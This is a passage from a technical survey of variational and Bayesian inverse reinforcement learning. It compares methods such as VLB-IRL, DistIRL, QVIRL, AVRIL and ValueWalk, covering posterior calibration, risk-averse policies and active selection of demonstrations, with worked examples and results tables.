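$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1\mid s_t,a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t)).$$

Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. If every step is optimal, a trajectory $\tau$ has probability

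$$p(\tau\mid\mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1) \;\propto\; p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr).$$

This is a posterior over trajectories, and the reward function is an input to it.

Exact inference in this model goes wrong when transitions are random, because conditioning on success makes lucky outcomes likelier. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth −10 otherwise. The average is −9, but exact inference gives $\log(0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-10}) \approx -2.3$, as if the agent could count on being lucky. Levine corrects this with variational inference, using an approximating distribution that keeps the true transition probabilities. Up to a constant, the bound is

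$$\log p(\mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \bigl(r(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so maximising it produces the soft-optimal policy from the section on identifiability. The bound is on the probability of optimal behaviour under a known reward. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reinterprets K-learning, a 2018 method by O'Donoghue, as a modification of this framework that addresses the separate problem of statistical inference.

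Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same kind of trajectory distribution but computes a point estimate of the reward, choosing the value that makes the demonstrations most probable. The trajectory distribution stays wide however many demonstrations there are, because it describes randomness in the demonstrator's behavior. Getting a reward posterior would require adding a prior over rewards and applying Bayes' theorem to the maximum-entropy likelihood.

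### A bound that involves optimality

Gui and Doshi add an unknown reward to Levine's model. In their method, VLB-IRL, each state-action pair produces a reward value $r_t$, which determines how likely the step is to be optimal. They derive a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed trajectories, and the only part of it that depends on the reward is

$$-\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\mathcal{O}_t\mid r_t)\,\|\,p(\mathcal{O}_t\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

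Both distributions describe the binary optimality variable. For $p$, the method uses a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. For $q$, it uses the estimated advantage of the action over the state's average value:

$$q(\mathcal{O}_t=1\mid r_t) = \sigma\bigl(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\bigr).$$

Training adjusts the reward until the two agree. If the classifier outputs 0.8 for a transition between two states that are both worth 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward moves towards $\ln 4 - 9 + 10 = 2.39$.

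The derivation allows $r_t$ to be a random draw around a mean, but Gui and Doshi want its variance to be small because their approximation error grows with it. (Their printed objective adds a multiple of the variance to a quantity they maximise, so the sign is probably a misprint unless the multiplier is negative.) The method returns a single reward function.

Under this objective, if the learner imitated the demonstrator perfectly, the best possible classifier would output 0.5 for every action they take. All the advantages would then be zero, so the reward would not favor any of those actions over the others. The paper does not discuss this awkward consequence. In the experiments, the researchers kept the model with the highest return from each training run, which was not necessarily the final one.

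The policies performed well. On a simulated four-legged robot, VLB-IRL scored 5,422, compared with 5,547 for the demonstrator. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the learner to fool a similar classifier, scored 5,321. With demonstrations from a less skilled agent that scored 4,588, VLB-IRL scored 5,125. In a task where a robot feeds a person, VLB-IRL scored 88, while the best alternative scored −30 and the demonstrator 118.

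Gui and Doshi also found that the gap in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's shrank during training, and took this as a sign that the learned reward was approaching the true one. But a potential-shaped reward would close this gap too. They acknowledge that they have not established how tight their bound is.

### Bounds on information

In GAIL, the classifier, or discriminator, also supplies the learner's reward. If it becomes too accurate, its output barely changes when the learner improves slightly, so the learner gets little guidance. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit its accuracy by adding noise. An encoder turns each state into a distribution $E(z\mid s)$ over an internal code $z$, and the discriminator sees only a sample of the code. Training keeps the average divergence from a standard Gaussian $m(z)$ below a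 limit $I_c$:

$$I(s;z) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(E(z\mid s)\,\|\,m(z)\bigr)\bigr] \;\le\; I_c.$$

The variational bound is thus an upper bound on the mutual information between states and codes, which measures how much the code reveals about the state. For example, if the encoder gives every demonstrator state the code distribution $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$ and every learner state $\mathcal{N}(-1,1)$, the average divergence is 0.5, the limit in the imitation experiments. Even an ideal discriminator would then be right only 84% of the time.

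The method computes the reward from the mean code for each state, without the noise. In a backflip task, the bottleneck reduced the average joint error from 0.74 to 0.36 radians. Peng and colleagues also added the bottleneck to adversarial IRL (AIRL), which builds an explicit reward function into the discriminator, and tested whether the learned reward transferred to a mirrored maze.

| Method | C-shaped maze | S-shaped maze |
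|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 | −0.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.1 | −0.1 |
| Noisy encoder without the information limit | −25.5 | 62.3 |
| Noisy encoder with the information limit | −10.0 | 74.0 |
| Information limit and gradient penalty | −9.2 | 156.5 |
| Demonstrator | −5.1 | 153.2 |

Combining the bottleneck with a gradient penalty, another way of smoothing the discriminator, matched the demonstrator in the S-shaped maze. The effect of the bottleneck alone is less clear there, because the scores of 62.3 and 74.0 are averages over five runs with standard deviations above 30. The bottleneck can produce a reward that transfers better, but its noise does not indicate where transfer might fail.

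Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a variational bound to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its next state. The empowerment $\Phi(s)$ is the largest mutual information between action and next state that any way of choosing actions can achieve. Because this is hard to compute, they train a model $q(a\mid s,s')$ to guess the action from the states before and after it, which gives a lower bound:

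$$I(a;s'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(a\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(a\mid s,s')\bigr],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the action. In the two-state world, staying and switching always lead to different states, so the next state reveals the action and both states have an empowerment of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the door from A jammed, the empowerment of A would be zero. The rewards have no influence on either figure.

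Their method uses empowerment as the potential in a shaping term. The discriminator is

$$D = \frac{\exp(f)}{\exp(f)+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = r(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

We can work out which reward this favours. If the learner's policy matched the demonstrator's, the ideal discriminator would output 0.5, so $\exp(f) = \pi(a\mid s)$ and

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s').$$

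With deterministic transitions, this is the formula of Cao and colleagues for all rewards compatible with a soft-optimal policy at $\beta = 1$, with empowerment in place of the free function $v$. The method therefore resolves the ambiguity by a convention, and demonstrations cannot test that convention. (In practice the match is only approximate, partly because the learner's training also favours empowerment.)

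The convention worked in the two transfer tests. Qureshi and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot and used it to retrain one with two disabled legs. The new policy scored 348, compared with 176 for AIRL with a state-only reward and 433 for a policy trained on the true reward. In a maze with a moved wall, the corresponding scores were −7.0, −8.1 and −5.0. Each run produces one reward function, with no estimate of how much other compatible rewards would differ in the new environment.

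### Ensembles of point estimates

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same demonstrations, but with different random initial weights or different resamples of the data. The user treats their disagreement as uncertainty. This involves no variational bound, and whether the disagreement resembles a posterior depends on the details, as the two-action example shows.

When the demonstrator has taken action 1 eight times out of ten and every ensemble member is trained to the MAP estimate, all members reach the same single peak, and the ensemble has no spread. Without the prior, ordinary gradient ascent raises one reward by as much as it lowers the other. All members then reach the same difference of 1.39 between the two rewards, but each keeps the sum of its starting rewards, so they disagree only because their random starting values differ.

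Resampling adds uncertainty about the difference, but with ten choices, about 11% of the ensemble members would be trained only on examples of action 1, and their estimated difference would grow without limit. With 1,000 choices, this almost never happens. The variance of the difference is then about 0.006, the same as in the exact posterior, and the starting values act as a prior for the sum. In a neural network, it is much harder to tell what prior the starting weights and the optimiser imply.

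### Distributional IRL

Wu and colleagues presented *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method, DistIRL, gives each state-action pair a reward distribution $q_\phi(r\mid s,a)$, such as a Gaussian or a skewed Gaussian. An agent receives a new draw from this distribution each time it takes that action in that state. The return, which is the discounted sum of these draws along a trajectory, is therefore also random.

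Most IRL methods use only the average return, so they cannot distinguish a reward that is always 1 from one that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A risk-averse demonstrator would treat these rewards differently. DistIRL therefore compares whole distributions, using first-order stochastic dominance. One return dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to fall at or below that threshold. Writing $F_E$ and $F_\pi$ for the cumulative distribution functions of the demonstrator's and the learner's returns, the violation of dominance is

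$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FSD}} = \int \max\bigl(F_E(z)-F_\pi(z),\,0\bigr)\,dz.$$

If the demonstrator always earns 1 and the learner earns 0 or 2 with equal probability, their averages are the same, but the violation is 0.5. The violation comes from thresholds between 1 and 2, which the learner exceeds half the time and the demonstrator never exceeds.

Wu and colleagues turn this score into a likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D}\mid r) \propto \exp(-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FSD}})$, and substitute it into the ELBO. The reward distribution then minimises

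$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FSD}}\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\phi(r)\,\|\,p_0(r)\bigr),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior, usually a standard normal. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take states from the demonstrations, and sample rewards for the demonstrator's actions and for the learner's actions in those states.
2. Update a network that estimates the distribution of the learner's return.
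3. Update the learner's policy to increase a risk measure of that return, usually the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, plus a bonus for randomness.
4. Update the reward distributions to reduce the loss above.

### Noise or uncertainty

A variant of the two-action example shows the difference between uncertainty about a fixed reward and noise in the reward itself. Suppose the reward for action 1 is on average 1.39 higher than for action 2, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ picks action 1 with probability 0.8. This gap could be the same every time, or it could vary between occasions with a standard deviation of 1, in which case the demonstrator knows only the average when choosing.

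| Choices observed | Posterior standard deviation of the average difference | Standard deviation between occasions, fixed rewards | Standard deviation between occasions, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The observer's uncertainty about the average shrinks to zero in both versions because the difference is identifiable, but the noise does not shrink. A complete Bayesian treatment of noisy rewards would need both a reward distribution for each action and a posterior over the parameters of that distribution.

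DistIRL learns only one distribution over rewards, $q_\phi$, and Wu and colleagues describe it in two ways. They introduce it as an approximation to the posterior $p(r\mid\mathcal{D})$, but they also say that their method captures the rewards' own distribution, whereas Bayesian IRL captures only uncertainty about parameters.

The algorithm draws a new reward at every step, which fits the noise interpretation. Suppose the reward for staying in B in the two-state world has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With a new draw at each step, the return from staying forever has mean 10 and standard deviation 2.3. If the reward were fixed but unknown, one draw would apply to every step, and the standard deviation would be 10.

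Like AVRIL's objective, DistIRL's loss does not depend on the amount of evidence, because duplicating every demonstration leaves both return distributions unchanged. DistIRL therefore fails the test for a posterior over fixed rewards.

The spread of the learned reward distribution is still not a reliable estimate of noise. In the example above, the demonstrator's choices depend only on averages, so they carry no information about the noise. A risk-averse demonstrator's choices carry more, but a single choice is still not enough to separate the noise from the average. For example, a demonstrator who judges options by the average of their worst 5% of outcomes values a Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at $\mu - 2.06\sigma$, so a noisy reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is worth the same to them as a guaranteed reward of −1.06. Wu and colleagues acknowledge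 that demonstrations alone do not determine a unique reward distribution, and that the result depends on the prior and the chosen family of distributions.

The loss has a further problem, which the paper does not mention. Neither of its terms can be negative, and both are zero if every state-action pair keeps the same standard normal prior. There is then no divergence from the prior, and no violation because all trajectories of equal length have the same return distribution. A reward distribution that contains no information from the demonstrations therefore minimizes the loss for any policy. Useful results must depend on the path that the alternating updates take, since minimizing the loss does not require them.

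The cause is similar to the missing denominator in Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood. A reward that fits every possible dataset equally well should give each dataset a low probability. The normalising constant that would impose this penalty generally depends on the reward, but Wu and colleagues drop it because they treat it as independent of the reward.

### What the DistIRL experiments measured

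The first experiment used a five-by-five grid with two goals, one with a reliable reward and one with a noisy reward of mean 1 and variance 1. A risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL identified both goals and the high variance at the noisy one. A Bayesian IRL baseline recovered the average rewards reasonably well, apart from some false high values, but missed the variance. This is expected because a posterior over a fixed reward is not meant to reproduce the noise. DistIRL's success relied on the right attitude to risk, since a lower average reward at the noisy goal could explain the same preference.

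The second experiment used recordings of mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards. Wu and colleagues divided the behaviour into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred rewards from 159 sequences. They compared these rewards with dopamine measurements that they had not given the algorithm. The average inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, and the skewed version of DistIRL matched the shape of the dopamine distribution better than the Bayesian baseline did. This comparison is the most direct evidence that the fitted spread can capture real variation, although the average rewards explain only about 9% of the variance in average dopamine.

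The third set of experiments used simulated robots with random penalties. For example, the half-cheetah robot lost 70 points with probability 0.1 whenever it ran too fast. Each method learned offline from ten demonstrations by a risk-averse agent.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
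| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL came close to the demonstrator's score in all three tasks. An appendix gives 3,540 for DistIRL on the half-cheetah, the same as the demonstrator's score in the main table, so one of the figures may be a copying error. ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL, two earlier IRL methods, assume the demonstrator is indifferent to risk, which puts them at a disadvantage here.

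In further half-cheetah tests, replacing the dominance score with a comparison of averages reduced the result to 0.22, on a scale where the worst variant scores 0 and full DistIRL scores 1. Performance also depended on the risk measure. The raw score was about 3,540 when the learner maximised the average of its worst 5% of outcomes, but 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure, so a user needs to know roughly how the demonstrator feels about risk.

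Wu and colleagues also reduced the number of demonstrations from ten to one. The score fell from 3,540 to 3,238 on the half-cheetah and from 1,526 to 1,152 on the walker. They did not report the width of the fitted reward distributions. Measuring that width as demonstrations are added, once with fixed rewards and once with noisy ones, would test whether it depends on the noise, the amount of evidence or mainly the prior.

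## How accurate and useful the approximate posteriors are

Researchers can compare an approximate reward posterior with samples from the exact posterior, with the true reward in a simulated world, or with the demonstrator's behaviour. A poor approximation can pass several of these tests. Most of the evidence on AVRIL and QVIRL comes from the 2026 paper by Bajgar and colleagues that introduced QVIRL.

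### What each test can miss

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to MCMC samples | How far the approximation is from the exact posterior | Wrong correlations, if it compares one reward at a time |
| Density at the true reward | How much probability density the approximation gives the true reward | Unused evidence, if the exact posterior is itself close to the prior |
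| Interval coverage | How often 90% intervals contain the true reward | A method that ignores the demonstrations |
| Simulation-based calibration | Whether true rewards fall evenly among samples from the approximation | The same, unless the checked quantity involves the demonstrations |
| Held-out action likelihood | How well the method predicts new choices | Errors in anything that choices leave undetermined |
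| Return of the resulting policy | How well an agent performs with the inferred reward | The width of the distribution, if the policy uses only the mean |

Coverage depends heavily on which quantity is checked. In the two-action example, the factorised Gaussian treated the two rewards as independent. The next table gives the probability, under the target posterior, that each of the Gaussian's 90% intervals contains the true value.

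| Choices observed | Each reward | Sum of the rewards | Difference between the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 67% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 10% | 98% |

The approximation is slightly too cautious about the difference but badly overconfident about the sum, so a researcher who checked only the difference would miss the overconfidence.

Checking a single interval width can also hide errors at other widths. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that covers the whole distribution. Applied to IRL, it works as follows:

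1. Draw a true reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations by an agent pursuing that reward.
3. Run the inference method on the demonstrations and draw $L$ reward functions from the result.
4. Pick one quantity, such as the reward of a particular state, and count how many of the $L$ draws fall below its true value.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the inference is exact, every count from 0 to $L$ is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the approximation is too narrow, the true value often lies outside all the draws, so the histogram has peaks at both ends. A peak in the middle means the approximation is too wide, and a slope means it is biased.

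The test needs no samples from the exact posterior, but a method that always returned the prior would pass it. The true reward and the draws would then come from the same distribution, so the counts would be uniform. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) argues that the test's sensitivity depends on which quantities are compared. Comparing the likelihood of the demonstrations exposes this failure. The true reward usually makes them more probable than a random draw from the prior does, so the counts would be mostly high instead of uniform.

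A flat histogram also shows calibration only on average. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated over the whole prior, not for any single true value. A method's posteriors could therefore be too narrow for some demonstrations and too wide for others. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of simulation-based calibration that checks the inference for the data actually observed, which is closer to what a user with one set of demonstrations needs to know.

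*Bayesian Workflow* also warns that the repeated fits take a lot of computation, but this is manageable for QVIRL in small worlds. At 2 to 15 minutes per run, a thousand runs would take 33 to 250 hours on one processor core, and they could run in parallel. Bajgar and colleagues instead report coverage at the 90% level.

### Why good imitation is weak evidence

A reward and its shaped versions predict the same choices, so a distribution that put all its probability on the wrong one would express no uncertainty and still predict held-out actions as well as the true reward does.

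A bad score is more informative than a good one, because a posterior that predicts poorly must be wrong about something the demonstrations could have revealed. In their 2024 paper on ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues measured the log-likelihood of actions in 100 held-out trajectories. As the number of demonstrations grew, ValueWalk's predictions improved and became more certain, as they should. AVRIL's predictions tended to become less certain, and they improved consistently only in Lunar Lander. With few demonstrations there, AVRIL's average log-likelihood was about −10. Guessing evenly among the four actions would score −1.39, so AVRIL must have given almost no probability to some actions that the demonstrator took. This is a sign of overfitting, which averaging over a posterior should reduce.

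### One hundred random gridworlds

The most direct test of accuracy uses 100 random eight-by-eight grids with five actions. With probability 0.1, a random action replaces the intended one. Each square's reward is drawn from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which is also the prior. In each grid, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ gives five demonstrations of five steps. Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior. They tuned AVRIL's $\lambda$ on ten other grids to bring its posterior as close to the reference as possible.

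| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to ValueWalk's reward samples | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance to ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

The first row gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, two Gaussians of equal width whose means differ by 0.5 are 0.5 apart. By this measure, AVRIL's posterior is three and a half times as far from the reference as QVIRL's.

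AVRIL is clearly overconfident. If all its distributions were centred correctly but too narrow by the same factor, a coverage of 52% would mean that they were 43% as wide as they should be, and the log density at the true reward would be about −3.9. The actual figure is −7.6, so AVRIL must be far more wrong about some squares than others. In the three-by-three grid described earlier, its distributions for some squares also narrowed almost to a point.

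For QVIRL, the second and third rows are weaker evidence than they look. The study has no row for the unchanged prior, but we can calculate what it would score. Because the true rewards come from the prior, its 90% intervals would contain them 90% of the time. Its expected log density would be

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\times 3^2) - \tfrac12 \approx -2.52.$$

ValueWalk improves on this by only about 0.09 per square, and QVIRL by 0.08. With 25 choices spread over 64 squares, the demonstrations give little information about most individual rewards, so even the exact posterior stays close to the prior. QVIRL's match with ValueWalk on these two measures shows that it is not overconfident, but not that it extracts the right information from the demonstrations.

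The distance in the first row is a better test of that, but it is not given for the prior either. By Talagrand's inequality, a distribution whose KL divergence from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $D$ can be at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ away from it. An average divergence of 0.09 per square therefore puts the prior within about 1.2 of the reference, closer than AVRIL. This is puzzling, because Bajgar and colleagues selected $\lambda$ to minimise this distance and found that a small $\lambda$ returns AVRIL to the prior. Perhaps they did not try a small enough value, or did not compute the distance by averaging over single squares. QVIRL's distance of 0.486 is well below the 1.2 limit, but the prior's could be too.

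The last row compares predicted policies by total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move between actions to make two predictions agree. QVIRL scores 0.207 and AVRIL 0.250, a much smaller gap than in the first row. A researcher who measured only predicted behaviour would see a modest difference between the methods, even though their reward distributions differ greatly in quality.

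On average, QVIRL assigns about a fifth of the probability to different actions than the reference does. Errors in the correlations between rewards could cause this without affecting the measures that treat each square separately. The softmax formula is another possible cause, since it can be off by ten percentage points when there are five actions, as in the example of the robot and the four doors.

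ValueWalk is also an imperfect reference, since its coverage of 88.8% is three standard errors below 90%. One reason may be a mismatch between the prior and the way Bajgar and colleagues generated the grids. They made the 10% of squares with the highest rewards terminal, along with some random ones. The learner is given the locations of the terminal squares, which are evidence that many of those squares have high rewards, but the prior treats all squares alike.

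### Cautious policies

A posterior lets an agent avoid actions that would be disastrous under some plausible reward. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent can reach the goal by a shortcut through a square of unknown reward or by a longer, familiar route. After one demonstration by someone who started elsewhere, the shortcut has an expected value of 8.0 and the longer route 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the unknown reward lowers the shortcut's value to 2.7, so a cautious agent takes the longer route.

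A more common measure of risk is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst cases, here the worst 10% of reward functions under the posterior. The figures above imply a standard deviation of 2.65 for the shortcut's value. If its distribution is Gaussian, its CVaR is $8.0 - 1.755\times2.65 = 3.3$. An agent that maximises CVaR would then also take the detour, even though the shortcut has only about a 15% probability of being worse.

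Here the worst cases are candidate reward functions, only one of which is true, so more demonstrations can reduce the risk. DistIRL, in the previous section, also averaged over the worst cases, but those were random outcomes of an agent's actions.

On the 100 grids, Bajgar and colleagues computed two policies from each method's distribution, one that maximises the mean return and one that maximises CVaR. They evaluated every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's samples. A random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100.

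| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean return under ValueWalk's posterior | Mean return in the worst 10% of that posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

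QVIRL's mean policy comes close to ValueWalk's, so its average rewards are good enough for planning. Its cautious policy lowers mean return by 17 points and raises return in the worst 10% by only 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of about 3 to 4. ValueWalk's cautious policy lowers mean return by 4 points and raises return in the worst 10% by 2, which is also within the standard errors. On these grids, planning with QVIRL's mean reward and ignoring the uncertainty would do about as well as the cautious policy in the bad cases, and better on average.

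Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. One likely cause is that its Gaussian shape misses the longer left tails noted earlier, where the bad cases are. Correlations between rewards also matter, because the risk of a path depends on whether its squares are likely to be bad together, but they don't affect the coverage of single rewards. If a path crosses ten squares whose rewards each have a standard deviation of 3, the undiscounted total has a standard deviation of 9.5 when the rewards are independent and 13.1 when each pair has a correlation of 0.1.

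AVRIL's mean policy does worse than acting at random, although its predicted choices were not much further from the reference than QVIRL's. The paper says that maximising CVaR lowers the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's rises from 5.4 to 27.1. AVRIL's CVaR-maximising policy is better than its mean policy on every measure in the table. This would be impossible if AVRIL's distribution were accurate, because the mean policy would then have the highest mean return.

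The optimal policy for the true reward scores only −4.1 in the worst 10% of the posterior because it crosses squares that the demonstrator never visited. Those squares are good under the true reward, but an observer couldn't rule out that they were bad.

ValueWalk's mean policy scores 112 on average under the posterior but 75 under the true reward. With a calibrated posterior, these averages should agree over many grids before any rescaling. Two features of the study contribute to the gap. Dividing by the range of the true returns gives extra weight to grids where there was little true reward to gain. The best squares are also terminal, so an agent can collect their rewards only once, while the prior still allows an unvisited ordinary square to have a high reward that the agent could collect repeatedly by staying there. The paper does not separate these effects.

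### Choosing the next demonstration

Demonstrations take people's time, and many repeat information the learner already has. Active IRL uses the current posterior to choose the state from which the next demonstration should start.

A learner that requests demonstrations where the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict can stop learning altogether, because an action can be hard to predict even when there is nothing left to learn from it. Suppose that in one state, two actions are known to be equally good. In another, the demonstrator takes the first action either 90% or 10% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. The predicted probability of the first action is 50% in both states, but only a demonstration in the second is informative. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) found this failure in a rule of this kind that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023. In a grid with a "jail"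 that no action can leave, the rule selected the jail for every demonstration.

Expected information gain (EIG) avoids this problem. For a demonstration $\tau$ starting in state $s_0$, the gain about the reward is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{r\mid\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid r,s_0}\bigl[\log p(\tau\mid r,s_0) - \log p(\tau\mid s_0,\mathcal{D})\bigr].$$

The rule compares how well the learner can predict the demonstration now with how well it could if it knew the reward. In the first state of the example, the two predictions are the same, so the gain is 0. In the second, the gain from one choice is $0.69 - 0.33 = 0.37$ in natural-log units. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapted this rule to whole trajectories.

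An agent that only needs a good policy doesn't have to know every reward. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose demonstrations by regret, the value an agent loses by following its current policy instead of the optimal one. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, repeats four steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and find the optimal policy for the most probable one.
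2. For every state, compute this policy's regret under each sampled reward.
3. Take the 95th percentile of the regrets in each state, called the value-at-risk.
4. Stop if the highest value-at-risk is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, ask for the correct action in that state and return to step 1.

Unlike CVaR, value-at-risk ignores how bad the cases beyond the percentile are. For example, if the regret is 1,000 under 4% of the sampled rewards and 0 under the rest, the value-at-risk is 0. Another weakness, according to Bajgar and colleagues, is that the regret in a state may come from a mistake much later on the path, where a question would be more useful.

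Brown and colleagues sampled the posterior with MCMC. On eight-by-eight grids, their rule for choosing questions reduced regret faster than an earlier one based on uncertainty about the demonstrator's policy. In a grid with a barrier, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst regret below 0.01. They also simulated a robot learning where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The value-at-risk stayed above the robot's actual worst placement error and came closer to it as demonstrations accumulated. This was a favourable test of the bound because the simulated demonstrations came from the same family of rewards used in the robot's model.

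The stopping rule relies on the tail of the posterior, so the robot stops asking too early if the approximation is too narrow and may never stop if it is too wide. In the two-action example, QVIRL's distribution for the difference between the actions still has mean 1.63 and variance 1.26 after unlimited choices. Its fifth percentile is $1.63 - 1.645\times1.12 = -0.22$, so the value-at-risk of taking action 1 stays at 0.22. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would keep asking about this choice forever, whereas under the exact posterior the value-at-risk is zero after ten choices.

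The 2025 paper by Bajgar and colleagues introduces a rule called PAC-EIG, which seeks information about whether the current policy's actions are correct. Its goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove that the expected number of demonstrations needed is at most

$$\frac{4\,h_{\max}\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}{\delta\,\bigl(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\bigr)^2},$$

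where $h_{\max}$ bounds the initial uncertainty about which actions are correct. They describe this as the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes. The bound is extremely loose. For a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it is about nine trillion demonstrations. In experiments on grids of this size, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the same standard within 50 questions. The proof also assumes an exact posterior, so it does not cover variational approximations.

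In those experiments, the agent's task always began in one of two squares, so many other squares hardly affected its performance. The algorithm could query the correct action in any square, and the weighted rule resulted in clearly less regret than either ActiveVaR or information gain about the reward. On eight-by-eight grids where the task could begin anywhere, ActiveVaR performed about as well as both information-based rules.

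The 2026 paper tested whether variational posteriors can replace MCMC for choosing which demonstrations to request. On random grids, each method started with one demonstration and requested up to 30 more, each five steps long, using information gain about the reward to choose them. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, the MCMC method, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. AVRIL has no distribution over action values, so the researchers sampled rewards from it and solved a planning problem for each, which would be too slow in a large environment.

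In Lunar Lander, the algorithm chose among 100 candidate states and received ten steps of demonstration per request. QVIRL did substantially better when it chose states by information gain or ActiveVaR than when it chose them at random. This shows that its uncertainty is useful for choosing where to request demonstrations, but the ranking of states can be right even when the stated uncertainties are all too large or too small. Random choice is also a weak baseline. A comparison with requests chosen by disagreement among an ensemble of point estimates would show whether this task needs a variational posterior.

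### Lunar Lander, Highway and Atari

The larger experiments measured imitation in Lunar Lander, where the learner receives eight numbers describing the spacecraft, and in Highway, a driving simulator where it receives the positions and speeds of its own car and the four nearest ones. Bajgar and colleagues trained demonstrators by reinforcement learning and compared QVIRL with AVRIL, behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn and an ensemble of IQ-Learn models. IQ-Learn is a strong imitation method that learns a single set of action values.

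QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer trajectories than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. All the methods reached that level with 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. QVIRL also predicted held-out actions well after a single trajectory, when the others overfitted. We would expect this benefit from averaging over uncertainty when data is scarce. However, the researchers gave QVIRL the demonstrator's true $\beta$, which a user would not know if the demonstrator were human.

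For the Atari games, QVIRL learned from raw screen images, with 20 demonstrations per game. The table gives average scores with standard errors, and the log-likelihood of held-out actions.

| Method | Pong: score | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: score | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 |
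| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 |
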